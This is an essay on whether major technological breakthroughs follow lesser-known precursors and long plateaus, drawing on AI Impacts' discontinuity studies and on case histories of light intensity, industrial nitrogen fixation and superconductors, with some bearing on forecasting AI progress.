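# Lesser-known advances before major breakthroughs, and the stagnation around them

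## The claim, its terms, and how a jump in progress is measured

Many famous inventions had less famous forerunners. Engineers had been building brighter lamps for decades when the first laser worked in 1960, and farmers could buy fertilizer made from nitrogen in the air before anyone made it by the Haber-Bosch process, which supplies most of it today. Sometimes the forerunner came after a long period, in a few cases centuries, when performance had barely improved. This matters to people who forecast technology, particularly artificial intelligence, because if the pattern is regular, a modest advance after a long lull might be an early sign of a much bigger one.

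In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa wrote that big, famous advances tend to follow lesser-known but still notable ones, and that these "often follow a long period of stagnation". Korzekwa is a physicist who worked at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. He came to the idea while the group was searching history for sudden jumps in technology. He kept finding that progress just before a candidate jump had been fast enough to shrink or eliminate the jump.

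Penicillin, for instance, arrived when doctors already had a drug for bacterial infection so much better than the older treatments that people called it the "magic bullet". Steamships cut the time to cross the Atlantic to a quarter over about a century, and the telegraph and the aeroplane both first crossed it during that period. Even nuclear weapons came a few years after a notable improvement in conventional explosives, which had progressed slowly for decades before that.

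Korzekwa put limited weight on these claims. He said he aimed to present them rather than justify them, and he had looked for counterexamples but done no serious statistics. The forerunner pattern is one of four in his essay. The others are that first versions are nearly always poor, that progress speeds up after a major advance, and that experts keep disagreeing about what will work until it does. He put the chance that at least one of the four is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. If they were independent and equally likely to be mostly wrong, the chance for each would be about 16%. But he called the speeding-up pattern less robust than the others and the forerunner pattern less robust still, so that one should be the most likely to be mostly wrong.

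Korzekwa also offered what he called a boring explanation. Between about 1700 and 2000, progress on many measures was accelerating, and every point on a steeply accelerating curve follows a period of unprecedented progress. Any date in those centuries, whether or not it is famous, would therefore have notable advances just before it. He found it plausible that this accounts for the whole pattern, though he wasn't entirely convinced. He suspected that the same pressures, such as war in the case of explosives, produce both the small advance and the big one, and that people search more widely once the usual method stops improving.

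Most of Korzekwa's cases began as suggestions of where technology might have jumped, many of them crowd-sourced, and the search favoured technologies whose progress could be tracked with a clear number. One reader complained that the sample left out technologies that developed steadily, such as computers and guns. Korzekwa thought the objection was basically right, but noted that a couple of his own examples, penicillin and the Haber process, had turned out not to be jumps.

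A worse problem for forecasters is that Korzekwa started from famous successes and looked back for forerunners. The sample can show how often a breakthrough had a forerunner, but because it leaves out forerunners that led nowhere, forecasters can't use it to estimate how often one leads to a breakthrough.

He wrote that if AI follows the pattern, progress leading up to an important new method or capability is more likely to be accelerating than stagnant, with the stagnation coming earlier. On his account, the field to watch for a breakthrough is therefore one that stagnated for a long time and has recently begun to advance, rather than one that is stagnant now. He added that the breakthrough may not build directly on the notable advances that precede it, and that AI is unlikely to fit the default pattern neatly.

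### Five terms and two orders of events

Ordinary words for progress are loose enough to make the pattern true of almost anything, so some definitions are needed.

A *breakthrough* is an advance that people widely credit with opening a new capability or changing how they solve a problem. A *precursor* is a notable but less famous advance that came before a breakthrough in the same line of performance or method. It is a *direct precursor* only if the breakthrough used its method, since two advances can improve the same measure in unrelated ways. A *plateau* is a period of years in which the best recorded performance on some measure improves little or not at all. *Dormancy* is the time between a precursor's appearance and its wide use or recognition.

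With these terms, two quite different histories both fit the loose statement that obscure advances and long lulls come before breakthroughs.

In one, a plateau ends with a minor advance and the breakthrough follows soon after. Superconductors are a fairly clean case. These are materials that lose all electrical resistance below some threshold temperature, and physicists had been trying to find ones that work warmer. The record stood at about 23 kelvin from 1973 to 1986, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30. In 1986 researchers found an unusual ceramic that reached that supposed limit. As Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts, the big leap came the next year, when a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin. The first ceramic was a direct precursor of the second, and it came at the end of a thirteen-year plateau. (It was hardly obscure, though.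 It won a Nobel Prize, and most people outside physics could name neither material.)

In the other history, the advance comes first and then goes unused, so the lull falls between the precursor and the breakthrough. Penicillin's development ran about ten years late, which Korzekwa attributes largely to scientists doubting or misunderstanding what it could do. Einstein proposed the basic mechanism of the laser in 1917, forty-three years before anyone built one.

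A forecaster has to look for different things in the two histories. When a plateau ends with a precursor, the forecaster can watch for a stagnant record to start moving, which is a public event with a date. The forecaster then needs to know how long the gap to the breakthrough usually is, and how often nothing follows. With dormancy, the precursor's date is almost useless, since the wait may be three years or fifty. A flat record doesn't show that a breakthrough is far off, because the decisive idea may already be published. The forecaster has to ask what is still missing and whether somebody is about to supply it.

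The same breakthrough can also have both kinds of history. The idea behind the laser lay dormant before the laser was built. The brightness of the best available light also plateaued, then rose in a burst of progress in lamps and flashes before the laser arrived. Both accounts are correct, but someone who mixes them could count one case as evidence for two patterns.

### Turning a jump into years

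To say that a breakthrough was sudden, or that precursors made it less so, takes some way of sizing a step. AI Impacts does it in years. A *discontinuity* is a single step in performance, and its size is the number of years by which it beat the earlier trend. For a measure that grows by a steady percentage, the formula is

years = ln(new value ÷ value expected on trend) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

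where ln is the natural logarithm and the value expected on trend is what the old growth rate would have delivered by the date of the new record. Suppose something improves by 10% a year and a new device turns out twice as good as expected. The device is about seven years early. If the thing had been improving by 1% a year, the same doubling would be seventy years early.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes an equivalent calculation. The researchers convert the gain from the last record to the new one into years of progress at the past rate, then subtract the years that passed between the two records. In their example, which uses a straight-line trend, a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now jumps to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the past rate, and subtracting the five years that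 passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers report discontinuities of more than ten years and call those of more than 100 years large.

A small advance after a plateau can make this number very large, because the formula divides by the earlier growth rate, which is then close to zero. The Washington Monument, finished in 1884, was only about 6% taller than the record set by a medieval cathedral, yet it counts as more than a century ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built. But a breakthrough that only makes up for lost time doesn't count. If nothing improves for a hundred years and then exactly the progress expected over that century arrives all at once, the method finds no discontinuity.

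Precursors also affect how a jump is measured. The researchers keep the old baseline after one surprising record, but after two in a row they generally decide that a new, faster trend has begun and measure the next record against it. A breakthrough that follows two quick precursors therefore has to beat their pace, which is much harder than beating the pace of the centuries before them. This is a good part of why Korzekwa found that his candidate jumps kept shrinking.

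To deal with thin or noisy data, a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-formed trend. Those that passed are called *robust*. The group acknowledges that this judgement was made by eye.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in April 2020, gives the totals for 38 trends. (Grace has 37 in one place and 38 in another.) The researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Since one event can upset several trends, those 88 came from 63 events, and only ten events produced a discontinuity both large and robust:

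- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 about five times as heavy as any before it
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- the 90-kelvin superconductor of 1987

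In the survey, 32% of the trends contained at least one large robust discontinuity, and on average such jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. Both figures are on the high side because the researchers chose trends that they or others thought likely to contain jumps, and they treat the 32% as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition up to the 2012 network AlexNet, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

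None of this was a test of Korzekwa's pattern, but some of it is relevant. AI Impacts puts Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin of 1793 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. Two forgotten improvements, in 1747 and 1788, each appear to represent more than a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The data from the 1700s are poor, however, and these two jumps may only reflect missing records of smaller improvements in between. If the jumps are real, the obscure precursors contributed more than Whitney's gin did.

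For the Atlantic crossing records and most of the warship records, the researchers also noted whether progress or stagnation came just before each jump. They marked progress every time except for Columbus's second voyage. This agrees with Korzekwa's inference that stagnation seldom comes just before a major advance, but these records are for ships and vehicles, many of them on overlapping trends, and are far from a fair sample.

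Grace also noticed that fifteen of the trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. If the relationship is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon, which is roughly what would have to be true for a precursor to work as a warning. She called this a quick observation that somebody ought to check.

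Superconductors provide an example of a precursor and a breakthrough measured in these units. The 1986 ceramic was a 26-year step, which Grace doesn't count as robust because the earlier trend was uneven. The 1987 ceramic was a 140-year step. A forecaster who took the first seriously would have had about a year's notice of the second.

### Light, from focused sunlight to the laser

The brightness record is the clearest example of how much the answer depends on the baseline. It tracks light intensity, the power falling on a given area, in watts per square centimetre.

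For most of history, the most intense light anyone could make was sunlight focused through a lens. No lens can concentrate sunlight to a greater intensity than the surface of the sun, and the practical limit is about half that. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020) starts its record in 424 BC, the earliest date with firm evidence of burning glasses, and assumes that these were just strong enough to start a fire. In 1808 Humphry Davy isolated magnesium, which burns brightly enough for early photography. The maximum intensity grew by at most about 0.25% a year between the burning glass and magnesium.

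Arc lamps, which drive a current through gas until it glows, came out of the same series of experiments. Early arc lamps burned in open air and were apparently no brighter than magnesium, but by the mid-1930s mercury arcs in gas-filled tubes were the brightest light sources AI Impacts could find.

The argon flash followed in 1943. The Manhattan Project needed extremely fast photographs of the explosions that compress plutonium, and its scientists produced the light by packing argon gas around high explosive. The shock wave strips electrons from the argon, and the gas heats to around 25,000 kelvin. Arc lamps, flash tubes and bare explosives had reached only 4,000 to 5,000. The record rose from 13,200 watts per square centimetre, set by an arc lamp in 1936, to 600,000, a 45-fold increase. Using the formula with the average growth rate since 424 BC, just under 0.4% a year, the flash was about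 1,000 years early, as AI Impacts reports.

Earlier light sources got brighter mostly by getting hotter. A laser instead stores energy in a material and releases it as light waves that are in step, so the limits on hot objects don't apply to it. The best lasers now reach intensities 16 orders of magnitude higher than the argon flash, but the first laser, in 1960, was not a discontinuity on this measure.

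The reason is the rule about two surprising records in a row. The arc lamp of 1936 and the argon flash of 1943 were both far above the ancient trend of 0.4% growth a year, so AI Impacts started a new trend from the lamp. Brightness rose 45-fold in the seven years between them, or about 72% a year. At that pace the expected record for 1960 is some 10,000 times the argon flash, and a source would have to be more than 200 times brighter than that to count as ten years early. A laser exactly on the new trend would count as zero years early, even though it would be more than 2,000 years early by the ancient trend.

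The size of the argon flash's jump, measured in years of progress, is just as sensitive to the assumed growth rate. At a rounded 0.4% a year, light intensity grows about 54-fold in a thousand years. At 190% a year, the rate AI Impacts gives for 1943 to 2008, the same gain takes less than four years.

However, the 190% figure is probably a mistake. Growth of 190% a year for 65 years would multiply intensity by about 10 to the 30th power, but the group puts the total gain since the argon flash at 16 orders of magnitude, which works out to 76% a year. Grace gives 90% for the same period. Most likely, someone misreported a yearly factor of 1.9 as growth of 190%. The table shows how large the 45-fold step of 1943 is relative to each baseline.

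| Baseline | Yearly growth | Years of progress in the step |
|---|---|---|
| 424 BC to 1808 | 0.25% | about 1,500 |
| 424 BC to 1943 | just under 0.4% | about 1,000 |
| 1943 to 2008, from the 16 orders of magnitude | 76% | about 7 |
| 1943 to 2008, as Grace gives it | 90% | about 6 |
| 1943 to 2008, as AI Impacts prints it | 190% | under 4 |

Correcting the slip changes the later figures by a few years but doesn't change the conclusion. The flash came seven years after the arc lamp, which is on time or slightly late by any of the later rates, so by those rates it was not a jump. But nobody in 1943 could have used those rates, and a forecaster then would have seen a thousand-year leap. The flash could be recognized as an ordinary point on a steep curve only in hindsight, from 2008.

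Light broadly fits the claim, with a very long lull followed by a burst of lesser-known sources and then the laser within a generation. The details are less certain. Korzekwa estimated many of the intensities himself from indirect information, and no second researcher checked them. Grace judged the argon flash not robust, so it is missing from the list of ten. Nobody at AI Impacts looked closely at arc lamps between 1808 and 1936. The group's impression is that they improved gradually, but if they stagnated and then jumped, the 1936 lamp would itself be a large discontinuity. Korzekwa's essay names the arc lamp as the first source to beat focused sunlight, while the light-intensity study names the argon flash.

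The argon flash was a precursor of the laser but not a direct one, because the laser's development did not draw on exploding argon. Theodore Maiman got the first laser to work by shining a high-power flash lamp on a ruby rod, so the electric flash lamp was a direct precursor. It held no brightness record after 1943, so someone following only the record would have overlooked it.

### Nitrogen before Haber and Bosch

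Nitrogen fixation means turning the nitrogen in the air, which most plants can't use, into compounds they can. By the 1890s European chemists were worried about the supply of Chilean natural nitrate, which was used in fertilizer and explosives. In 1898 the British scientist William Crookes warned of a food crisis if nobody found a substitute. Ammonia made directly from nitrogen and hydrogen by the Haber-Bosch process became the main substitute.

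One of Korzekwa's examples is the Haber process, which he dates to 1920. He says that two other processes came first, in 1910 and 1912, and that the later one was more than twice as good as the earlier. All three dates are too late. He doesn't name the two earlier processes, but they are presumably the electric arc and cyanamide processes, the main industrial rivals to Haber's.

| Process | Korzekwa's date | First patent or demonstration | Working production |
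|---|---|---|---|
| Electric arc | 1910 | 1903 | 1905 (small works), 1907 (full scale) |
| Cyanamide | 1912 | 1898 | 1907 |
| Haber-Bosch ammonia | 1920 | 1909 | 1913 |

*The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (Travis, 2015) gives the dates for the first two. The arc process uses a sort of artificial lightning to make nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. Every attempt before the turn of the century failed. An American company tried it at Niagara Falls in 1902 and closed within two years because its furnaces were too complicated to scale up.

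Early in 1903 the Norwegian physicist Kristian Birkeland was demonstrating an electromagnetic cannon when it short-circuited, and he saw the magnetic field bend the flames. Within weeks he and the engineer Samuel Eyde had filed a patent for a furnace that uses a magnet to spread an electric arc into a disc of flame. Construction of a small plant at Notodden in Norway began in 1905, and full commercial production followed in October 1907. Arc furnaces used so much electricity that the factories stood next to waterfalls. A rival furnace from the German chemical firm BASF used about 67,000 kilowatt-hours for every ton of nitrogen.

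The cyanamide process fixed nitrogen by another route. Calcium carbide, made from coal and lime, absorbs nitrogen when hot. The German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro patented work on carbides and nitrogen in 1895, and in 1898 they and a colleague identified the product as calcium cyanamide. By 1901 Frank's son and a co-worker had established that it releases ammonia in soil. The first factory, in Italy, failed because its externally heated vessels wore out. Adolph Frank pointed out that the reaction, once started, could keep the carbide hot with the heat it gives off. With new ovens built on that principle, the factory was producing at a rate of 4,000 tons a year in 1907. By 1912, fourteen cyanamide factories were running around the world.

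*Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) dates Fritz Haber's decisive experiment with ammonia to July 1909. Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch of BASF then spent several years scaling up the process, and the company's plant at Oppau started production in 1913.

The example still holds after the correction, but in a weaker form. Two lesser-known processes did come before the famous one, and both were making saleable fertilizer six years before it was. But Korzekwa's sequence, in which each process improved on the last, no longer holds. The arc and cyanamide processes both reached working production in 1907, and cyanamide was, if anything, the older discovery. Korzekwa doesn't say what he measured to get his factor of two. Energy use is the most likely candidate, but a difference in energy use between two rival factories of the same year isn't progress over time.

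There is no proper plateau here either, because before about 1903 industrial fixation from the air had produced a string of failures and no record that could level off. Neither process was a direct precursor of Haber's. The closest thing to an industrial precursor was a false start in 1900, when the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald told BASF that he could make ammonia from its elements over hot iron wire. Bosch, then a junior chemist there, showed that the ammonia came from a compound of iron and nitrogen. Haber's groundwork was a series of measurements from 1905 onwards and a quarrel over them with the physical chemist Walther Nernst. Gerhard Ertl, a chemist who wrote a preface to Johnson's book, believes that Haber would not have succeeded without it.

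For a forecaster at the time, the precursors were fair evidence that industrial nitrogen was coming but poor evidence of which process would produce it. In November 1907 the head of BASF told the Prussian government that the firm's arc process was "epoch-making". This was a reasonable view, because the process worked, investors were putting large sums into Norwegian hydroelectric power, and Ostwald's attempt to make ammonia had failed. Less than two years later Haber's apparatus was running, and in 1911 BASF gave up its share in the Norwegian arc business.

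The confusion over dates has a cause that will affect other cases too. Johnson argues that a scientific breakthrough is a drawn-out process that people later reduce to a single event. Chemists knew of ammonia synthesis at the start of the nineteenth century, Haber found workable conditions in 1909, and BASF sold the product in 1913. A comparison is fair only if it dates the precursors and the breakthrough by the same stage. The gap between them is two years if we date the precursors by their factories and the breakthrough by its laboratory apparatus, but six if we date everything by full-scale production.

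### Can progress always be made to look smooth?

A critic of Korzekwa's essay raised a more basic objection, that anyone can find any pattern in the history of technology by choosing the technology, the measure and the years. The critic argued that every innovation continues an earlier trend on some measure, so the existence of such a measure explains nothing. For example, the first nuclear bombs look ordinary on explosive power per dollar, but in the critic's view that measure misses everything important about them.

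The critic can find support in AI Impacts' own results. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes grow exponentially. But the sizes of British warships, used in place of the missing record of ships in general, fit a hyperbola better (a curve that steepens towards a vertical line), and on that curve Grace finds the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The two estimates use the same ship and the same measure, and differ only in the curve fitted to the earlier points. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of about 2,000 years for a message of 140 characters. But it was so slow that a steamship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words, so a historian who cared about long letters would find no jump.

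AI Impacts excluded measures that someone had built to contain a jump (its example is the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street) and measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It also modeled trends as straight lines or steady percentage growth unless the data clearly demanded another shape. These rules help prevent invented jumps but do less to prevent invented smoothness. In practice, the researchers often chose measures based on what data they could find.

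Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not a law that always holds. He said nuclear weapons didn't follow the usual pattern, for understandable reasons, and he kept them in the class of comparable technologies as an exception.

That fairly answers the charge that he would explain away any counterexample, since he had just accepted one. But he never counted cases, so we still don't know how often "usually" is. Counting would require choosing the measure of progress before knowing the outcome, and the light record suggests that this is hard. To anticipate the laser in 1935, someone would have had to track peak intensity, but people building bright lamps then mostly cared about how long the light lasted and how much of it there was.

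## Why progress stands still for years

Long lulls are part of Korzekwa's pattern, but if most technologies stall now and then for ordinary reasons, a forecaster can't learn much from a stall in one of them.

In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger took eleven series of performance figures, on subjects from farm tractors to particle accelerators, and marked by eye where progress seemed to stop and start again. He counted 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years and ranging from 5 to 53. By these figures, the technologies spent about 45% of the time on plateaus.

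Between 1898 and 1997, the land speed record had plateaus of 12, 24 and 27 years, which add up to 63 of the 99 years. The record for the greatest height anyone has reached didn't change for 16 years after 1935. It then rose as far as the Moon, and the record set in 1970 still stood when Heninger wrote in 2023.

He did no statistical analysis, and his averages need careful interpretation. Two of the 18 plateaus, both in particle accelerators, are periods when progress slowed without stopping. At least three others were still going when the data ended, so they lasted longer than he counted. But someone who marks plateaus by eye will miss the short ones, which raises the average.

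### What can stop progress

Heninger lists some possible causes without matching them to particular plateaus, but cases aren't hard to find.

Sometimes a physical limit stops progress. One of his examples is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the engine's cold temperature to its hot one, both in kelvin. An engine running between 800 and 300 kelvin can therefore turn at most 62.5% of its heat into work. The limit on focused sunlight was similar, but it applied to lenses and not to light in general, and it stopped mattering once people could make something hotter than the sun.

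A design can also run out of improvements. Devendra Sahal, whose book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981) supplied some of Heninger's data, used the term *technological guidepost* for a basic design that sets the direction of later work. Engineers keep its few essential features and improve everything else. Once they have the best possible version, progress stops until somebody introduces another basic design.

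Stewart (2015), in *Superconductivity in the A15 Structure*, counts more than sixty metallic compounds with a crystal structure called A15. Compounds from this family held the record for the warmest superconductor from 1954 to 1986. The record rose from 18 to 23 kelvin in the first 19 years, then did not improve for the remaining 13.

Progress can stop for lack of demand. The *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of 1858, was meant to carry passengers to the Far East, but the demand never came. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. By Grace's account, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Progress can also stop when people want something but can't find the money for it. After the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858, it took eight years to get another one working, and Grace attributes most of that delay to lack of support.

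War can delay progress by diverting effort. The *Daily Mail* suspended its prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic during the First World War, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight in 1919, soon after the war ended. Several of Heninger's plateaus cover the Second World War. The land speed plateau that began in 1939 lasted 24 years, about four times as long as the war, so the war alone doesn't explain it. War also speeds some things up, and Alcock and Brown's plane was a modified bomber.

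Finally, governments can forbid the next step. Heninger gives no example of this, but the largest nuclear explosion is one. The Soviet Union set off a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, and two years later it signed a treaty with the United States and Britain against testing in the atmosphere, in space or under water. Nobody has set off a bigger one since. (The treaty can't take all the credit, as armed forces had little use for a bomb that size.)

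The cause of a plateau matters to a forecaster because it affects how hard the next step is. If a design has reached its limit, somebody has to find a new one. If demand or money is missing, the next step may be easy and can come as soon as somebody wants it. Grace suspects that demand was missing before the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 25 miles up when the previous record was around one mile. If so, engineers could have built such a gun some time earlier, but had no reason to until the German army wanted to frighten Parisians.

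### The flat top of the S-curve

People often describe the life of a single design with a *logistic curve*, which is shaped like a stretched S:

performance = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, t is the year, m is the year when performance reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. The yearly gain is proportional both to the performance already achieved and to the fraction of the ceiling still left. Early on, nearly the whole ceiling is left, so growth is close to exponential. Later, the gains shrink towards zero as performance nears the ceiling.

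A design with a ceiling of 100 and k = 0.2 reaches 50 in year m, 88 ten years later, 98 after twenty years and 99.8 after thirty, so the third decade would look like a plateau.

Now suppose a second design has the same steepness but a ceiling of 1,000, and reaches its halfway point fifty years after the first. In year 30, the first design is at 99.8 and the second is at only 18. The second catches up in year 39 and reaches 500 by year 50.

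The record at any date is whichever of the two is higher, so until year 39 it is the same as it would have been without the second design. A statistician who fits a logistic curve to the record in year 35 will get the same ceiling, steepness and midpoint whether or not the second design exists, and better data on the record wouldn't help. The statistician would have to measure the second design separately to find it improving by about a fifth each year while still far below the record.

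A flat top is therefore good evidence that one design is nearly finished, but it isn't evidence about what comes next, in either direction.

### Plateaus with no obstacle

There is a duller explanation for some plateaus, which is that records get rarer even when nothing is in the way.

Suppose that a field makes a series of independent attempts, all drawn from the same distribution, so that later attempts are no better on average than earlier ones. A chemist who makes new compounds at random and tests each one is roughly in this position. The chance that the tenth attempt is the best so far is 1 in 10, because the best of ten is equally likely to be any of them. For the hundredth attempt it is 1 in 100. The expected number of records in n attempts is the sum of all these chances:

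1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

This comes to about 5.2 records for 100 attempts and 7.5 for 1,000, so the last 900 attempts add only 2.3 records on average.

The record after n attempts still stands after m attempts if the best of all m was among the first n, which has a probability of n/m. After 100 attempts, there is a 50% chance of no new record in the next 100 and a 10% chance of none in the next 900. If a field makes the same number of attempts each year, it always has a 50% chance of going without a new record for at least as long as it has already existed. The average wait for a new record is infinite because n/m shrinks so slowly as m grows. These results hold for any distribution of outcomes, as long as there are no ties.

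In most fields, people make more attempts as time goes on, so records come sooner than they would if effort stayed constant. If the total number of attempts ever made grows by 5% a year, records arrive about once every 20 years on average, which is close to Heninger's average plateau. The match is a coincidence, since the 5% figure is arbitrary, but it shows that plateaus of that length can appear without any obstacle to progress.

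Chance can't explain Heninger's whole collection, though. Three of the series, on tractors, locomotives and steam power plants, are averages over many machines, and the statistics of record-setting don't apply to averages. Engineers also copy the last success and improve it rather than trying designs at random, which is probably why he found whole decades of steady progress between the plateaus.

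A forecaster needs to know more than the best result so far to tell bad luck from a real obstacle. The attempts that fell short of it are probably the most useful evidence. If the cause is only bad luck, they should look much the same from one decade to the next. If there's a real obstacle, the typical attempt keeps improving while the best one doesn't, so results pile up just below the best. Counting the attempts also helps, since a drop suggests that people lost interest or money.

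The way a plateau ends also gives evidence about its cause, though too late to help forecast the end. If attempts are independent, one record doesn't make another more likely to follow soon. If a new design has removed an obstacle, several records tend to follow quickly, all using that design.

### Superconductors from 1911 to 2026

Superconductors are a good case for studying why progress stalls, because their history is long and the researchers wrote down what they were thinking. Many of the main records below come from the historical account in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026). A gigapascal is roughly 10,000 times atmospheric pressure.

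| Year | Material | Temperature (kelvin) | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 | Ordinary |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 | Ordinary |
| 1954 | Niobium-tin | 18 | Ordinary |
| 1973 | Niobium-germanium | 23 | Ordinary |
| 1986 | Lanthanum-barium-copper oxide | 35 | Ordinary |
| 1987 | Yttrium-barium-copper oxide | 93 | Ordinary |
| 1993 | Mercury-barium-calcium-copper oxide | 133 | Ordinary |
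| 1994 | The same oxide, squeezed | 164 | 31 gigapascals |
| 2015 | Hydrogen sulfide | 203 | 160–200 gigapascals |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250–260 | 180–190 gigapascals |
| 2025 | Lanthanum-scandium hydride | 298 | 260 gigapascals |
| 2026 | The 1993 oxide, squeezed and released | 151 | Ordinary |

For the first six decades, the record temperature for superconductivity rose slowly and fairly evenly. In a 1973 letter to the magazine *Physics Today*, Bruce Friday drew a straight line through the records so far. The line reached room temperature in about 2840, according to Pickett (2018) in *Room Temperature Superconductivity Revolution*. The record stopped rising in 1973.

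The thirteen flat years that followed could easily have happened by chance, so their length is no evidence of an obstacle. If physicists had tested materials at random and at a constant pace since 1911, the chance of no new record between 1973 and 1986 would have been 62/75, or 83%. If the number of attempts had grown by 5% a year, the chance would still have been about 53%.

The metals being studied probably had a ceiling on the temperature at which they could superconduct, so the lack of progress was more than bad luck. Bernd Matthias, the leading experimenter in the field, had drawn up rules for finding better superconductors: use transition metals such as niobium, aim for certain ratios of electrons to atoms, and prefer cubic crystals. The rules were based on what had already worked, so they kept people searching among similar metals. Pickett writes that the materials that looked most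 likely to superconduct at much higher temperatures turned out to be structurally unstable, or entered some other state, such as magnetism, instead.

The standard theory of superconductivity, the BCS theory of 1957, didn't impose a limit of about 30 kelvin, though this seems to have been a common belief. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* quotes a University of Cambridge teaching page, according to which the theory appeared to set that limit. Pickett writes that Phil Allen and Bob Dynes showed in 1975 that the theory puts no limit on the temperature at all. In 2001 Japanese researchers found that magnesium diboride, which breaks all three of Matthias's rules, superconducts at 39 kelvin by the ordinary mechanism. The metals that physicists had been working with may well have had a limit near 23 kelvin.

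While the record stood still, chemists were making oxides, the kind of material that would later break it. In 1973 a group found an oxide of lithium and titanium that superconducts at about 13 kelvin, and in 1975 another group found an oxide of barium, lead and bismuth that does the same. That temperature was surprisingly high for materials with so few free electrons. The 1975 oxide attracted some work in the United States and Japan, but it became an insulator when researchers changed its composition to raise the temperature. According to *Superconductivity above 10 K in Non-Cuprate Oxides* (2010), most researchers didn't take oxides seriously as candidates.

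In 1979 chemists at the Kurnakov Institute in Moscow came close to discovering high-temperature superconductivity without knowing it. They made oxides of lanthanum and copper with barium, strontium or calcium added, and showed that the materials conduct like metals. Physicists later found that all three kinds of ceramic superconduct, at 25 to 40 kelvin. In *High-temperature superconducting ceramics (review of experimental results)*, Golovashkin (1987) thought the discovery could have come ten years earlier and attributed the delay to "some psychological barrier".

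In France, Claude Michel, L. Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau made a barium-lanthanum-copper oxide because they were interested in catalysts. They measured its conductivity only down to −100 °C (173 kelvin), which is nearly 140 degrees too warm to detect superconductivity. According to a story that circulated later, Raveau took the old samples off the shelf and found that they superconducted too.

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who put this together at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, came from research on oxides and had little stake in the older metals. The plateau was part of their reasoning. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), they said that an outsider who looked at the flat record since 1973 would naturally conclude that the old metals weren't worth pursuing. This is one case that supports Korzekwa's guess that people search more widely once the usual method stops improving.

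Bednorz and Müller looked for oxides in which the electrons interact strongly with the surrounding atoms, because in BCS theory that interaction produces superconductivity. Nickel and copper seemed promising because their ions can distort the crystal around them. Starting in 1983, they worked on nickel oxides for two years without success. In late 1985, Bednorz found the French paper while searching the literature. He made a set of similar compounds within a day, then set them aside until mid-January because of a research director's visit and his own holiday.

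When he finally cooled a sample, its resistance fell by half at 11 kelvin. Within two weeks, the two men had raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 kelvin. They were also lucky that their method didn't produce the compound they were trying to make, because that compound turned out not to superconduct.

Physicists in Europe and the United States were sceptical until a Tokyo group confirmed the result in November 1986 (Muller and Bednorz, 1987, *High-temperature superconductivity*). Progress was fast after that. Ching-Wu Chu's group in Houston raised the new material's transition temperature to 52 kelvin by putting it under pressure, which suggested that a modified oxide might go higher at ordinary pressure. Early in 1987, Chu and his collaborators replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 kelvin.

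Chance is a poor explanation here. At least four more records followed the 1986 ceramic by 1993. For luck alone to produce four on average, the total number of materials ever tested would have had to grow about 55-fold in those seven years. Hundreds of scientists joined the search, so there were certainly many more attempts, but every new record came from a copper oxide. AI Impacts puts the rate of progress at 0.41 kelvin a year before the yttrium compound and 5.7 after it. Sahal's account fits well, because one basic design had reached its limits and another replaced it.

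Superconductors also fit both orders of events. The 1986 ceramic ended a plateau, and the chemistry behind it had been dormant for about seven years.

Progress with copper oxides then stalled too, though the length of the stall depends on the measure. At ordinary pressure, the record stayed at 133 kelvin for 33 years, from 1993 until 2026. Counting samples under high pressure, it stayed at 164 kelvin for 21 years, from 1994 to 2015. Heninger dates the stall from 1988 to 2015, presumably because the rise from about 125 kelvin in 1988 to 133 in 1993 looks small on a graph that also includes hydrogen sulfide.

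In 1968 the physicist Neil Ashcroft suggested that hydrogen, if squeezed until it became a metal, might superconduct at high temperatures. Compounds rich in hydrogen looked easier to make, but nobody knew which ones to try until, decades later, theorists learned to predict crystal structures by computer. One group predicted that compressed hydrogen sulfide would superconduct at about 80 kelvin, which prompted Mikhail Eremets to test it. Another group predicted about 200 kelvin for a form with more hydrogen, and Eremets's team measured 203 kelvin.

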